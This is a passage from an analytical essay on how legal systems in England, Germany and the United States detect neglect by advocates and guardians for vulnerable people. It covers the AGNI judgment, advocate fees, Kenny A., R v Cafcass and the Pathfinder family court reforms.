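The justices also separated consent from legal capacity. Someone who cannot legally decide where to live may still give "valid consent" if they are aware of their surroundings, have a basic understanding of their living arrangements and show that they accept them. Hilder (2026), in *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16*, a note the court's senior judge wrote for colleagues the same day, adds that mere compliance is not enough and that consent should not be inferred where there is serious doubt about the person's attitude. But the note also describes coercion as a necessary element of a deprivation of liberty, and says that it is difficult to find such a deprivation without an objection.

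The government expects the change to reduce the number of authorisations significantly in the long term, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026). Some of the people who fall outside the safeguards will be content with their homes and able to show it, but others will be unable to show whether they are. Under the guidance, a person is probably not deprived of liberty if physical disabilities prevent them from leaving and they cannot form a wish to leave. A woman with late-stage dementia may therefore lose independent scrutiny of her care because she is too ill to object to it.

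Several early rulings fit this pattern. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* reports on a man with severe learning disabilities and autism. Mills & Reeve's *An Important Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) covers BM, a teenager with similar disabilities, and the firm's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) describes twin sisters. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) covers the exception, the case of a woman in Oxfordshire.

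| Person | Some of the restrictions | Valid consent | Deprivation of liberty | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR, 25 | Continuous supervision, physical redirection | No | No | An independent advocate for twelve months, funded by the local authority |
| BM, 16 | Constant observation, locked doors, at least three staff | No | No | A social worker, a reviewing officer and local authority reviews |
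| Twin sisters, 18 | One-to-one supervision, locked external doors | No | No | Care reviews and a referral for advocacy |
| Woman born in 2001 | Locked external doors, staff support needed to go out | Unclear | Yes | The safeguards for deprivation of liberty |

In the first three rulings, the judges found that the people understood too little to give valid consent, but that they were not confined. The judges gave weight to the homelike setting and the protective purpose of the restrictions. These are sensible reasons not to compare a specialist home with a prison. They are much less useful for judging whether every restriction in the home is necessary, and Mrs Arden's bed rails also have a protective purpose.

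The judge in AR's case declined to order a mandatory review hearing, although anyone with a future dispute could return to court. His parents may well do so, because they wanted more contact with him. A person without such parents will depend largely on the local authority to review arrangements that it may have made itself. The judge in the twins' case took the useful precaution of making sure that both had been referred for advocacy before ending the proceedings.

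The Oxfordshire ruling reached the opposite result, even though the woman's restrictions look milder than BM's. Her grandmother said the woman wanted to come home, but the woman had told different people different things, so the judge inferred neither consent nor objection. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) found the outcome hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's reasoning and warned against treating it as a precedent. By November, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026) was describing the vast majority of the new rulings as specific to their facts. Later that month, the same website's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) reported the first detailed ruling on hospital treatment.

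### Reactions and guidance

Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society called the judgment "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’* reports their fear that hundreds of thousands of people could lose independent reviews and access to advocates, which would make unnecessary restrictions harder to find.

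Supporters see a return to common sense, a phrase from the title of mental capacity consultant Lorraine Currie's piece in Open Justice Court of Protection's *Commentary on the UK Supreme Court case about deprivation of liberty*. The Supreme Court argues that the law should respect the opinion of a disabled person who accepts their home, even if they lack legal capacity. This argument is strong for somebody who can form and show such an opinion, but it does little to justify withdrawing scrutiny from AR, BM or the twins, whose judges did not find valid consent.

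The charities' case is weaker where the old scrutiny consisted only of a judge approving a form on paper. *Re X* and *Re JM* suggest that *Cheshire West* gave more people a right to protection than the courts and the government were prepared to pay for. Still, an authorisation came with a review date and, in care homes, a representative, so even a poor process gave an outsider a reason to ask about the person.

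The June guidance tells practitioners not to mistake compliance for consent. They should read the notes, talk to family and staff, and consider whether sedatives or fear are hiding an objection. Assessing someone's wishes may take several visits. Doubtful cases should still go to the local authority or the court. In July, the directors of adult social services updated the tool councils use to prioritise new requests, as 39 Essex Chambers noted. The department updated its own guidance on 22 September. Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response* reports that the care minister promised further guidance in the autumn and warned against "superficial or rushed assessments", but announced no plans for legislation.

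Much now depends on who assesses the person's attitude, and when. Suppose Mrs Arden lives in England and already has an authorisation, but her representative has never visited. A council reviewer asks whether she objects to her care. The day staff say she is settled, and the representative agrees. Neither mentions that some nights she climbs over the rails, which the guidance would probably treat as a sign of objection. The reviewer decides that the safeguards no longer apply and lets the authorisation lapse. The representative's appointment ends too, and after that there is no formal occasion for anyone to ask him when he last saw her.

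## Who chooses, pays, supervises and removes the advocate

An opponent or an inquiring judge can sometimes catch a representative like Mrs Arden's, but only one case at a time. The people who choose, pay and can dismiss an advocate influence how he works in every case, and they can do this well or badly under either procedure.

### The judge who picks the advocate

In Germany, the family judge hearing a case chooses the child's advocate (Verfahrensbeistand). She has probably seen several advocates at work and may know who is good with small children. But professional advocates depend on these appointments for their income, and Heilmann warns that fear of losing the next one may keep an advocate from challenging the judge for bias, complaining about delay or appealing. An advocate who lets a bad decision stand for this reason has neglected the child, even if he visited four times and his visit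 records look good.

Heilmann worries that self-employed advocates may act as if judges punish awkward advocates, though he does not accuse judges of doing so. In Münder's study of child protection cases, advocates spoke of a "mental hurdle" and of the danger of trying to please the judge. Some judges said they appointed people partly because they had worked well with them before. They may have meant only that those people write clearly and meet deadlines, but advocates cannot be sure of that.

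Heilmann searched a legal database for decisions on complaints about delay and found only four from 2022. This is weak evidence that advocates are afraid to complain, since courts don't publish every decision and an advocate may think that complaining will slow the case further.

He would let a different family judge at the same court choose the advocate, which would probably require a change in the law. Researchers have criticised judges and advocates for being too close to each other, and he expects a separate judge to consider more candidates. The reform might achieve less in a small court, where the second judge could ask her colleague which advocate to choose.

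Austrian judges ask an agency, the Justizbetreuungsagentur, to propose suitable representatives for a child, then choose one of them. An advocate who has annoyed one judge can stay on the agency's register and work for other judges. Such an agency could also collect complaints from several courts and notice that they concern the same advocate, which no single judge can do.

German parents have little chance to object to the judge's choice of advocate. The judge must record in the file that she has seen the advocate's criminal record certificate, but she doesn't have to record proof of professional training. Heilmann thinks the parties should be told about an advocate's basic qualification, specialist course and later training. He also notes that published judgments contain almost nothing about whether an advocate was suitable, so the right to challenge the choice in a final appeal has had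 no noticeable effect.

When an American judge appoints lawyers case by case, they have the same reason to keep the judge happy. In Kentucky, courts appointed private attorneys as guardians ad litem. The Kentucky Auditor of Public Accounts' *Guardian Ad Litem Practices in the Commonwealth*, from about 1998, found that guardians, judges and family service workers had different ideas about what guardians did, and that participants in these cases doubted that all guardians investigated properly. The audit doesn't establish that fear of the judge made any guardians less diligent. A judge who expects little may keep appointing a guardian who does little, without either thinking anything is wrong.

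This pressure should be weaker where an advocate's income doesn't depend on appointments. The Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Representation of Children in Child Abuse and Neglect Proceedings* explains that federal law lets states use a trained lay advocate instead of a lawyer or alongside one. A volunteer has no income to lose, but a salaried lawyer has to please an employer, who may care more about the budget than about appeals.

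### What the fee rewards

Until 2025, a professional Verfahrensbeistand received 350 euros per child at each level of court, or 550 euros if the court also asked the advocate to talk to the parents and other people close to the child, as courts usually did. The rates had not changed since 2009. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechtsanwaltsvergütungsgesetzes und des Justizkostenrechts* (2024), a bill from the liberal FDP, pointed out that they reflected neither higher living costs nor the stricter demands on advocates since 2021.

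In January 2025 the Deutscher Bundestag passed a reform that replaced both rates with a single fee of 690 euros. The upper house agreed in March (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Neuregelung der Vormünder- und Betreuervergütung und zur Entlastung von Betreuungsgerichten*, 2025). The Deutscher Bundestag text sets a separate rate for siblings in the same household, from the second child onwards. Most advocates had been receiving 550 euros, so the new fee is an increase of about 25% after more than fifteen years.

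The increase makes the work more attractive but doesn't change the incentive to work quickly, because the advocate earns the same for a thorough investigation as for a quick one. He earns 46 euros an hour if he spends fifteen hours on a child, and 138 euros an hour if he reads the file, makes two telephone calls and finishes in five hours, which also leaves him time for two more children. German law doesn't limit how many cases he may take. Writing before the reform, Heilmann hoped that a higher fee would make advocates less inclined to take too many. It may do so for those who stop once they reach a certain income, but others now earn more from each extra case.

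The flat fee also has to cover expenses. In a case about contact with a child, the Federal Court of Justice refused an advocate's request for hourly pay, ruling that advocates may not bill by the hour even when the flat fee is inadequate for the work (decision reproduced in Omnilex, 2013). More recently, a Bavarian court also refused to reimburse an advocate's extra costs (Gesetze Bayern, 2024). An advocate who visits a child on the other side of the country therefore pays for the trip personally.

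Some appeal courts made advocates pay for interpreters. Heilmann feared that advocates would turn down children whose families spoke little German. An advocate who accepted such a case might talk only to whoever in the family spoke German best, who could be the parent he most needed to check. The reform lets the court approve an interpreter, whose costs the advocate can then recover.

Parents who can afford court costs may have to pay for the advocate. The FDP estimated that its bill would cost them about 6.95 million euros more a year. A parent who is charged has good reason to ask what the advocate did for the money, but cannot choose, instruct or dismiss him.

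For an adult like Mrs Arden, Germany may also appoint a professional guardian, or *Betreuer*, who manages her affairs long after the court case ends. The monthly rates in a presentation by BAGFW (2025), an umbrella body for German welfare associations, depend on the client's means and housing and on the guardian's pay level. For a client without money in a care home, the guardian receives 208 or 275 euros a month in the first year and 98 or 130 euros after that, however often he visits. At the lowest rate, forty such clients would bring in 3,920 euros a month before expenses, and seeing each of them once a month would mean about two visits every working day.

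### Kenny A. and the 439 clients

Salaried lawyers don't earn more by taking on more clients, but their employer may assign them more anyway. Fulton and DeKalb, two counties in the Atlanta area, employed salaried lawyers for children in foster care. In March 2004, Fulton had four lawyers for 1,757 children and DeKalb had five for 914. The children sued, and in *Kenny A. Ex Rel. Winn v. Perdue* (2005) a federal district court considered whether the lawyers could represent that many clients.

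The National Association of Counsel for Children recommended at most 100 clients per lawyer, assuming that a lawyer works 2,000 hours a year and spends 20 of them on each child. California's judicial council set a lower figure in 2002, after finding that underfunding had led to unmanageable caseloads. The ACLU of Southern California (2015) gives its "optimal" caseload as 77. Dividing 2,000 hours by each caseload gives a rough idea of what a child could expect:

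| Standard or county | Children per lawyer | Hours per child per year |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommended optimum | 77 | 26 |
| National association's maximum | 100 | 20 |
| DeKalb, March 2004 | 183 | 11 |
| Fulton, March 2004 | 439 | 4.6 |

The 4.6 hours had to cover visits, records, motions and every hearing, from the first one within 72 hours to the regular reviews. One Fulton lawyer testified that the only thing she did in every case was read the initial petition. She called meeting a child "aspirational" and did not know how many children she represented. Dorothy Murphy, a DeKalb lawyer, admitted that she had never met or spoken to 90% of her clients and said she did not know where many of them were.

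Lawyers rarely volunteer this kind of evidence about themselves. These two may have found it easier to be frank because the children were suing the counties, not them, and because an impossible caseload was a reasonable excuse. They might have answered more carefully if asked about a single missed visit. The children's case files also showed that lawyers had often failed to meet them or check that their foster placements were safe.

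The court rejected the counties' argument that other people would catch any mistakes. It wrote that judges "cannot conduct their own investigations" and depend entirely on others for information about the child. Citizen review panels relied on what the state and county agencies told them, and lay advocates served in only a few cases. A German judge could have sent for the records or asked to see the child, but she could not have hired more lawyers, and looking closely at one child's case would not have helped the lawyer's other 438 clients.

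The foster children sued as a group through an adult, Linda Winn, who acted as their "next friend". Children's Rights, an advocacy organisation from New York, filed the lawsuit in June 2002, according to the Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' *The Kenny A. vs. Sonny Perdue Consent Decree*. An outside organisation can compare hundreds of files and does not need further appointments from the local judges. It can also ask for a change in the number of lawyers, which no individual child's case could produce.

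The group could go to trial with evidence of a system-wide shortage and a substantial risk of harm, without proving that every child had received poor representation. The court decided that Georgia law gave foster children a right to effective counsel throughout these proceedings. It rejected the counties' argument that only the legislature could decide how much to spend. The court refused to dismiss the claims before trial, but it made no final finding that the lawyers had failed the children.

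DeKalb settled, promising in a *Consent Decree* (2006) that within 120 days no full-time lawyer would have more than 130 cases. This cap is above the national recommendation, and it limits lawyers to 130 clients only if each case concerns one child. But it is valuable because an outsider can check it by counting cases, without judging anyone's diligence.

Children's Rights' *Georgia county exits court oversight after reform of legal representation* later reported that DeKalb's lawyers regularly met children before hearings, in their foster placements and schools, and kept fuller notes of the interviews. It also reported better training and supervision. For Fulton, Children's Rights' *Unprecedented reforms transform legal representation for Atlanta foster youth* reported a significant improvement in the quality of representation. Children's Rights had brought the lawsuit and was describing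 its own success, though it could cite a progress report for Fulton.

These improvements in the lawyers' work do not by themselves show that the children were safer or found permanent homes sooner. A lawyer who visits more often may get one child home earlier but discover a reason to delay another's return. The state had also agreed in July 2005 to limit its caseworkers' caseloads, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kenny A. v. Perdue*. If children did better afterwards, the caseworkers might deserve the credit. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign similar children to lawyers with large or small caseloads. They would first count visits and motions, then find out where the children were living a year later and whether anyone had harmed them again.

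### R v Cafcass and the missing guardians

England had a similar shortage, but the children there lost in court. Cafcass employs most of the children's guardians who act in care proceedings, where a local authority asks to take a child into care. According to the High Court (2011), Cafcass had 1,130 family court advisers and could call on 300 self-employed practitioners. Its workload almost doubled between 2002 and 2010, from 75,370 children and their families to 142,544. Many areas set up duty schemes, in which an experienced practitioner read the papers of children who were still waiting for a guardian.

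The Official Solicitor brought a claim for four of these children, whom the courts called R, E, J and K. Solicitors Journal's *CAFCASS failures to appoint guardians do not breach children's rights* reported that the delays ranged from three to seven months and that the claimants' lawyers had chosen the cases as typical rather than the worst. K was six weeks old when his case began and just over eight months old when he got a guardian. J waited four months, although J's solicitor had told Cafcass the day after the first hearing that the court considered a guardian crucial.

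E never had a guardian. According to Cafcass, one of its officers told E's parents that he was the guardian, took no other part in the case and forgot to tell the court. E's solicitor remembered only that the officer might become available. Either way, E's parents could have wrongly believed that somebody was looking after their son's interests.

In *R v Cafcass* (2012), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether Cafcass had a duty to each child to provide a guardian promptly, or only a duty to run a national service. The children's lawyer argued that only Cafcass could supply a guardian, so a child it failed had no remedy unless it owed the duty to that child. But he could not say when a delay became unlawful. The High Court had already objected that this point would vary from case to case and that a court could identify it only in retrospect.

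*No breach by Cafcass* (New Law Journal, 2012) reported that the Court of Appeal dismissed the claim and found no breach of the children's human rights. Lord Justice McFarlane had great sympathy with the children's complaint. He explained that a guardian who starts promptly helps the judge plan the case, and that those early plans largely determine its course. By this reasoning, a diligent guardian who arrives after seven months may have missed the most important opportunities.

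The children had someone who could sue for them, and the threat of a lawsuit may have helped two of them, J and K. Their lawyers sent Cafcass a letter in March 2010 warning of the claim, and about two weeks later J and K had guardians. Cafcass maintained that it had allocated every guardian as soon as was reasonably practicable, so the timing may be a coincidence. If the letter worked, it may only have moved J and K ahead of other children in the queue.

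The cases had different outcomes partly because the claimants relied on different rights. The Georgia children had a right to effective counsel and asked for a better system in future. The English children asked the court to declare that Cafcass had acted unlawfully towards each of them, under a statute that the judges read as creating only a general duty. Cafcass accepted that a suitable claimant could enforce that duty, but the claimant would have to show that the whole service was failing, which is harder than showing that K had no guardian.

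J and K's solicitors noticed the missing guardians and kept asking for them. In English care proceedings, a child normally has both a guardian and a solicitor, an arrangement known as the tandem model, so one can notice if the other is absent. This check is probably weaker once the guardian arrives, because the guardian instructs the solicitor and, unless the court has already appointed one, also chooses the solicitor. A solicitor who hopes for more work from the same guardian may hesitate to report that the guardian rarely visits, much as a German advocate may hesitate to complain about the judge.

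### Removing an advocate or suing one

A German court can end the appointment of a child's advocate (Verfahrensbeistand) if keeping him would endanger the child's interests. Heilmann thinks this might cover an advocate who lacks the necessary qualifications. The rule should also cover an idle advocate, but a parent who asks for his removal must persuade the judge who chose him. The judge may suspect that the parent simply dislikes the advocate's report, and removing him means admitting a poor choice.

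It is easier for the judge to leave an idle advocate in place and choose somebody else next time than to remove him. This protects future children in her court, but the present child keeps the idle advocate, and judges in other courts don't learn about him. A diligent advocate considering an appeal also fears not being chosen again. Anyone who later looked at the court's appointments would see only that the judge had stopped using an advocate, not whether he had done too little or objected too much.

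Replacement also takes time. When R's guardian left Cafcass in April 2010, R waited almost a month for a new one. If Leah's judge expected to wait four months for another guardian, she might reasonably keep the one who had met Leah for twenty minutes and order him to do more. Bad guardians would be easier to dismiss if the service could afford spare ones, so the budget affects the fourth step of exposure as well as the advocate's daily work.

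The Georgia counties suggested that neglected children could complain to the state bar or sue their lawyers for damages. The court held that neither remedy would help, because both deal with individual lawyers and the problem was that the lawyers had too many clients. The remedies would be much better suited to a single idle lawyer in a well-staffed office. But even with an admission like Dorothy Murphy's, whoever sued for the child would have to show that a visit would have changed the result. Where the law gives an appointed advocate immunity from being sued over this work, the claim fails even if the file shows that the work was poor.

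Withholding the fee is simpler, since nobody has to prove that the child suffered. Heilmann cites an August 2022 decision in which the Munich appeal court held that an advocate earns nothing for wholly insignificant activity. That standard is so low that an advocate who read Mrs Arden's file and wrote two pages about her bed rails would probably still collect his fee.

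## Courts that moved from contest towards inquiry

England and Wales, Australia and New Zealand have given judges more control, and parents less, over the inquiry in disputes between separated parents. Similar cases have therefore gone through both procedures, sometimes in the same courthouse. These reforms ought to show whether inquiry is better than contest at revealing that a professional has neglected a child.

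In these disputes, courts in England and Wales can appoint a guardian for the child, but they rely mainly on family court advisers, who are social workers from Cafcass or Cafcass Cymru. An adviser looks into the child's situation and reports to the judge, but has no duty to argue the child's side. A two-year-old whose adviser never visits is still as badly off as one whose guardian never visits, because the judge is relying on somebody who doesn't know her.

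### The Harm Panel

The reform in England and Wales began with an expert panel, known as the Harm Panel, which examined how family courts deal with domestic abuse and other serious harm. In *Assessing Risk of Harm to Children and Parents* (Hunter, Burton and Trinder, 2020), the panel named four barriers to dealing with such harm properly: the adversarial system, a lack of money, poor coordination with other courts and agencies, and a "pro-contact culture", in which courts gave too much priority to keeping both parents in the child's life.

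The panel objected that adversarial procedure treats parents as equal opponents when one may be afraid of the other or have no lawyer. It also found that a large proportion of children were not directly involved, so courts relied on parents to say what their children wanted. When professionals did speak to a child, the conversation was usually brief.

Hunter argued in 2003 that lawyers inflame family disputes less than reformers believe. This is compatible with the panel's findings, since many of the parents it worried about were facing each other without lawyers.

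Some of the problems people described to the panel had little to do with adversarial procedure. One was "selective listening", in which professionals listened to children who wanted to see the absent parent but ignored or pressured those who did not, and a judge who leads the inquiry can be just as selective.

The panel received more than 1,200 responses and held discussions with parents, children and professionals, but it could not review individual case files. People with bad experiences had more reason to respond, so the responses are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The panel recommended an investigative, problem-solving approach and wanted the courts to explore advocacy and representation for children. The government began piloting the investigative approach as Pathfinder in Dorset and North Wales in February 2022, and renamed the pilot courts Child Focused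 Courts in March 2026.

### From two reports to one

Under the old procedure, the Child Arrangements Programme, an adviser carried out safety checks and wrote a short "safeguarding letter" for a first hearing six to eight weeks after the application. A judge who wanted to know more could order a fuller "section 7 report", which might take another twelve weeks. According to *Pathfinder pilots more than halving timescales in family courts*, in Today's Family Lawyer, the court then sought agreement at a second hearing and, if necessary, decided the case at a third.

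The new procedure puts most of the inquiry before the first hearing. As piloted, it had five steps:

1. **Application.** Within 48 hours, the court looks at the application and orders a Child Impact Report.
2. **Inquiry.** An adviser or a council social worker has about six to eight weeks to write it. The police and the local authority supply information in every case, and schools and doctors do so where appropriate. If there are signs of domestic abuse, a specialist service may assess the risk.
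3. **Reading the report.** A judge and a legal adviser read the report without the parents present. They may suggest settling out of court, order further investigation, make temporary arrangements or call a hearing.
4. **Decision.** The judge holds a hearing, which may be the only one.
5. **Review.** Three to twelve months later, somebody contacts the family to ask how the order is working.

The fifth step, the review, no longer exists. According to the Ministry of Justice's update on the programme, *Private Law Pathfinder* (2025), reviews confused families and were hard to run, and the agencies agreed to remove them in December 2024.

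The reform also redistributes advisers' time. The first official evaluation, *Private Law Pathfinder Pilot Process Evaluation and Exploratory Financial Analysis* (Barlow, Richardson Foster and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a safeguarding letter takes nine hours' work in England, a section 7 report 25 and a first Child Impact Report 19. Under the old procedure, a child got nine hours if the case needed only the letter and 34 if it needed both documents. Now every child gets 19 unless the judge asks for more. On these figures, the reform increases the average time spent on each child if fewer than 40% of the old cases led to a section 7 report, though it may still reduce the time spent on the hardest cases.

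The new procedure looks promising for the four-year-old who stopped talking at nursery. The adviser can telephone the nursery before the parents have met in court, and neither parent has to mention the problem first. But the adviser decides whether the call is appropriate, and if it is never made, the report the judge reads won't mention the boy's silence.

### The official evaluations

Barlow and colleagues interviewed 67 people who worked in or with the courts between September 2023 and January 2024. They compared two pilot areas with areas that still used the old procedure: Dorset with Swindon, and North Wales with Cardiff and South East Wales. Staff in the pilot areas thought that under the new procedure courts heard children earlier, gathered better information and finished cases sooner. One judge said of the children, "we're seeing them in about 70 per cent of cases".

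Barlow and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked the new procedure may have been more willing to take part in the evaluation. Cardiff was also preparing to adopt the procedure towards the end of the interviews. The evaluation did not examine the effect on court outcomes, so it does not show whether judges made better decisions about children.

It did estimate staff costs:

| Average direct cost per case | New procedure | Old procedure | Difference |
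|---|---|---|---|
| Dorset and Swindon, all staff | £1,890 | £1,980 | 5% lower |
| Dorset and Swindon, judges only | £193 | £419 | 54% lower |
| North Wales and Cardiff, all staff | £1,969 | £1,980 | 1% lower |
| North Wales and Cardiff, judges only | £143 | £417 | 66% lower |

Judges cost less under the new procedure because there were fewer hearings, but domestic abuse services added £151 a case in Dorset and £200 in North Wales. Overall, the new procedure was slightly cheaper if an old-style case took five hearings, as assumed, but more expensive if it took four.

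The evaluation had no reliable figures on how many families returned to court. Barlow and colleagues obtained a dataset for North Wales, but participants judged it inaccurate and said it didn't reflect their experience of fewer returning cases. They may have been right, since family court data are often poor, but their impressions are then the only evidence that fewer families returned. Lammy (2026), the justice secretary, later told Parliament without qualification that the model reduces the number of returning cases.

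In a second study, *Private Law Pathfinder Pilot*, Barlow, Richardson Foster and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 parents and carers and nine children between August and December 2024. Most of the children felt advisers had listened to them. Parents who had been through the old procedure thought the new one captured children's views better, although people disagreed about whether those views affected the result.

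A few mothers said the Child Impact Report left out domestic abuse they had told the adviser about. One, in Dorset, said the adviser had taken her former partner's word that there had been no abuse. She said she objected, but "nothing got done about it" and she did not hear from the adviser again. Barlow and colleagues did not check her account against the file, so the adviser may have had reasons she didn't know about.

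These families volunteered after Cafcass, local authorities or domestic abuse services contacted them. Only eight of the 39 adults were from Dorset. The interviews show how a report can go wrong, but not how often that happens.

### Seven and a half months

The government has mostly promoted the reform as faster. The Ministry of Justice's *Children to get swifter justice as new family court approach expands nationally*, a press release from March 2026, said that the courts had halved their backlogs and resolved cases up to seven and a half months sooner. The underlying figures are in the Ministry of Justice's *Pathfinder Programme Ad Hoc Management Information* (2025), which the ministry released in February and November that year. The Transparency Project's *New statistics on Pathfinder courts show dramatic drop in length of proceedings*, from a legal education charity, sets them out by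 area:

| Area | Average weeks per case, before and after | Open cases, before and after | Fall in open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Wales | 29 → 18 | 478 → 202 | 58% |
| Dorset | 38 → 27 | 511 → 246 | 52% |
| South East Wales | 37 → 12 | 1,082 → 450 | 58% |
| Birmingham | 53 → 23 | 1,846 → 648 | 65% |

The seven-and-a-half-month figure probably comes from Birmingham, where the average fell by 30 weeks. That equals seven and a half months if every month has four weeks, but just under seven calendar months. In the two original pilot areas, the average fell by 11 weeks. Today's Family Lawyer gives Birmingham's starting caseload as 1,456, but even on that figure the number of open cases more than halved.

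The new procedure does not account for all of this. The "before" figures for Birmingham and South East Wales are from August 2023, but the courts there adopted the procedure in spring 2024. In between, the ministry worked with them to clear old cases, because the first pilots had found it a burden to run two procedures at once. Part of the fall in open cases therefore came before the reform. Clearing old cases early also kept some of the longest ones out of the later average. The table has no comparison courts, so readers cannot tell from it how much durations would have fallen without the new procedure.

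Even so, the falls are large and occurred in all four areas, and fewer hearings should probably shorten cases. Months matter to a small child, so the judges' enthusiasm is understandable. But an adviser can also finish sooner by copying the police summary and skipping the visit.

By March 2026, the procedure operated in 10 of the 43 court areas, covering about a quarter of relevant cases. The government set aside £17 million for 2026–27, and Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judges welcome roll-out of Child Focused Courts* lists eight more areas due to start that year. The procedure should cover all of England and Wales by 2029.

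### Earlier experiments in Australia and New Zealand

Australia moved in this direction earlier. Its Family Court tried a Children's Cases Program from 2004, in which the judge took charge of the hearing from the start, and parliament wrote a similar approach into family law in 2006. McIntosh evaluated the pilot's effects on parenting and children's well-being that year. These are better measures than the number of weeks a case takes, but they still don't identify a poor report, because how a child fares also depends on whether the parents stop fighting and whether either home is good.

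New Zealand's Parenting Hearings Programme also let the judge decide which issues mattered and what evidence the court needed, and it combined mediation with judging. It was aimed at the roughly 5% of parenting disputes that conciliation did not settle. Judges had to decide these cases, about 650 of the 13,000 filed each year, and many later returned to court.

The programme never won enough support from family lawyers. Critics accepted that contest could harm families but doubted that changing a few parts of the process would have a lasting effect. They also questioned whether the court's rules allowed such changes. Their doubts about partial reform are reasonable, because a judge who controls the evidence still needs time and staff to gather it. England and Wales avoided part of this problem by paying for more of advisers' time at the start of a case, though judges there still depend on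 what the advisers find.

### Whether anyone checked the reports

A study of neglect would have to compare each report with what its author did, and neither English study did this. Cafcass managers may check reports, but the evaluations don't present such checks as evidence that the reports were good.

The gap continued after the pilots. In March 2025 the ministry was still studying how to carry out an impact evaluation, which it planned to commission later. A year later, after the national rollout was announced, an MP asked how the government would tell whether it had improved outcomes for children. In the answer, *Family Courts*, the minister Davies-Jones (2026) cited backlogs, case durations and the two published studies, but proposed no measure of the quality of Child Impact Reports.

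Davies-Jones said that the share of children whom social workers see more than doubles under the new procedure. This is the most relevant official figure, because a neglectful adviser might skip meeting the child. It would be more useful if the ministry also published how long the meetings lasted, how old the children were and what the advisers learned. Some of the Cafcass staff whom Barlow and colleagues interviewed thought they need not see the child for every report, for instance when the child was a baby, but a baby can show that something is wrong only if someone sees them.

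Satisfaction is particularly misleading where the child cannot speak. One child in the second study had read the Child Impact Report and said that the adviser had "listened to almost everything that we said". A two-year-old cannot check the report against the conversation in this way, and her parents may judge it mainly by whether it supports them. Parents in the study were generally positive when they had got the outcome they wanted.

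Staff also thought that the new procedure led to fewer appeals. That could mean that decisions had improved or that parents without lawyers had given up, and someone would have to read the reports to tell which.

Cafcass could test this directly by sending a second adviser, who had not seen the first report, to investigate one case in fifty, chosen at random. At 19 hours for each repeat, this would add only about 23 minutes to the average case. Two careful advisers may disagree about where a child should live, so the comparison should focus on whether the first missed facts that the second found easily, such as the boy's silence at nursery. The court would have to receive any important new facts before it decided.

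### When one report carries the case

A poor report can do more damage under the new procedure because fewer people get a chance to correct it. Under the old procedure, a thin safeguarding letter might lead to a section 7 report, sometimes by a different adviser. Families now usually deal with one adviser throughout, which staff see as a benefit. Parents don't have to tell a painful story twice, but there is less chance that a second adviser will discover what the first one missed.

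Fewer hearings have a similar effect. Suppose each hearing has a 20% chance of revealing that the adviser never saw the child. The chance that it comes out is 67% over five independent hearings, but 36% over two. The real difference is probably smaller, because a parent who doesn't know about the missed visit at the first hearing may not know at the fifth either. Three more hearings could also force a frightened mother to face her former partner three more times, so the court needs another way to check that the adviser saw the child.

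The report also has more influence because it arrives early. Sir Andrew McFarlane, who had said in *R v Cafcass* that early plans largely determine a case's course, called the Child Impact Report "the key change" when he welcomed the national rollout. An early start is a great advantage if the report is good, but if it leaves out the nursery, the judge may settle the main issues before anybody has heard about the boy's silence. Judges elsewhere have relied on untested reports in much the same way.

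The adviser also has to work quickly. Advisers and social workers told Barlow and colleagues that six to eight weeks could be too short, particularly when the case reached them late or a family was hard to meet. One pilot area had serious trouble recruiting advisers and used agency staff. *Insights from the Private Law Pathfinder Pilot* (2026), by Irwin Mitchell, a law firm that has used the new procedure, praised its speed but warned that it relies heavily on strong, consistent work from Cafcass.

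A domestic abuse specialist who assesses a mother independently may still contradict the adviser, as may the police record. But in one court, Cafcass staff had to carry out some of these assessments because the specialist service was short-staffed. And because the specialist assesses the parent's risk, the adviser may be the only person who has looked at the child's daily life. A domestic abuse worker suggested giving each child an independent supporter at the beginning, middle and end of the case, who would be another witness.

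Parents can still challenge the report. Davies-Jones said that they can comment on its recommendations, but they need to know what to look for and how to object. In the second study, parents with solicitors were mostly positive about the court process, while those without were mostly negative. Family Law's *Lawyers welcome child-focused courts rollout but warn of funding and implementation challenges* (2026) reports that the Association of Lawyers for Children called legal aid "chronically under-resourced" and said that some parts of the model were not working as intended. With fewer hearings, a parent has fewer chances to find a lawyer before the report influences the court's decision.

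The abandoned review was the last chance to notice a mistake, but it was always a weak safeguard. Courts had reviewed only three of the cases in the families study, and reviews did not routinely include speaking to the child. A reviewer who found that an order was failing could not reopen the case, so one of the parents had to make a new application. The ministry is looking for another way to support families after the final order. A check on the child would be more useful if the person making it could bring the case back to court.

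Reformers can reply that a careless report is a problem only for children who get one, and that contested proceedings often gave children nothing. Barlow and colleagues cite research on 40,000 cases from 2019–20, in which 52.1% showed no evidence that the child had taken part at all. Cross-examination about a report could not help a child when no report had been written. If advisers now see twice as many children, the reform may produce more bad reports and still leave fewer children unseen.

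This reply is strong for the four-year-old whose parents both kept quiet about the nursery, because his case might once have ended with only a safeguarding letter. It is weaker for a baby whom the adviser decides not to visit, because her file will now contain a Child Impact Report, which a judge may take as a sign that somebody has visited her.

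## Adding an appointed opponent to an inquiry

England and Wales made disputes between separated parents less adversarial, but in 2007 guardianship judges in the Bavarian district of Garmisch-Partenkirchen made their own inquiries more so. The judges already had a duty to establish the facts before approving a restraint such as bed rails or a belt, but their advisers nearly always recommended approval, so the judges began to appoint nurses to question it. The nurses came close to being *appointed opponents*, people with a duty to argue the side that nobody present has an interest in arguing. The founders called their scheme the Werdenfelser Weg, after the local region.

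### Several signatures and one account

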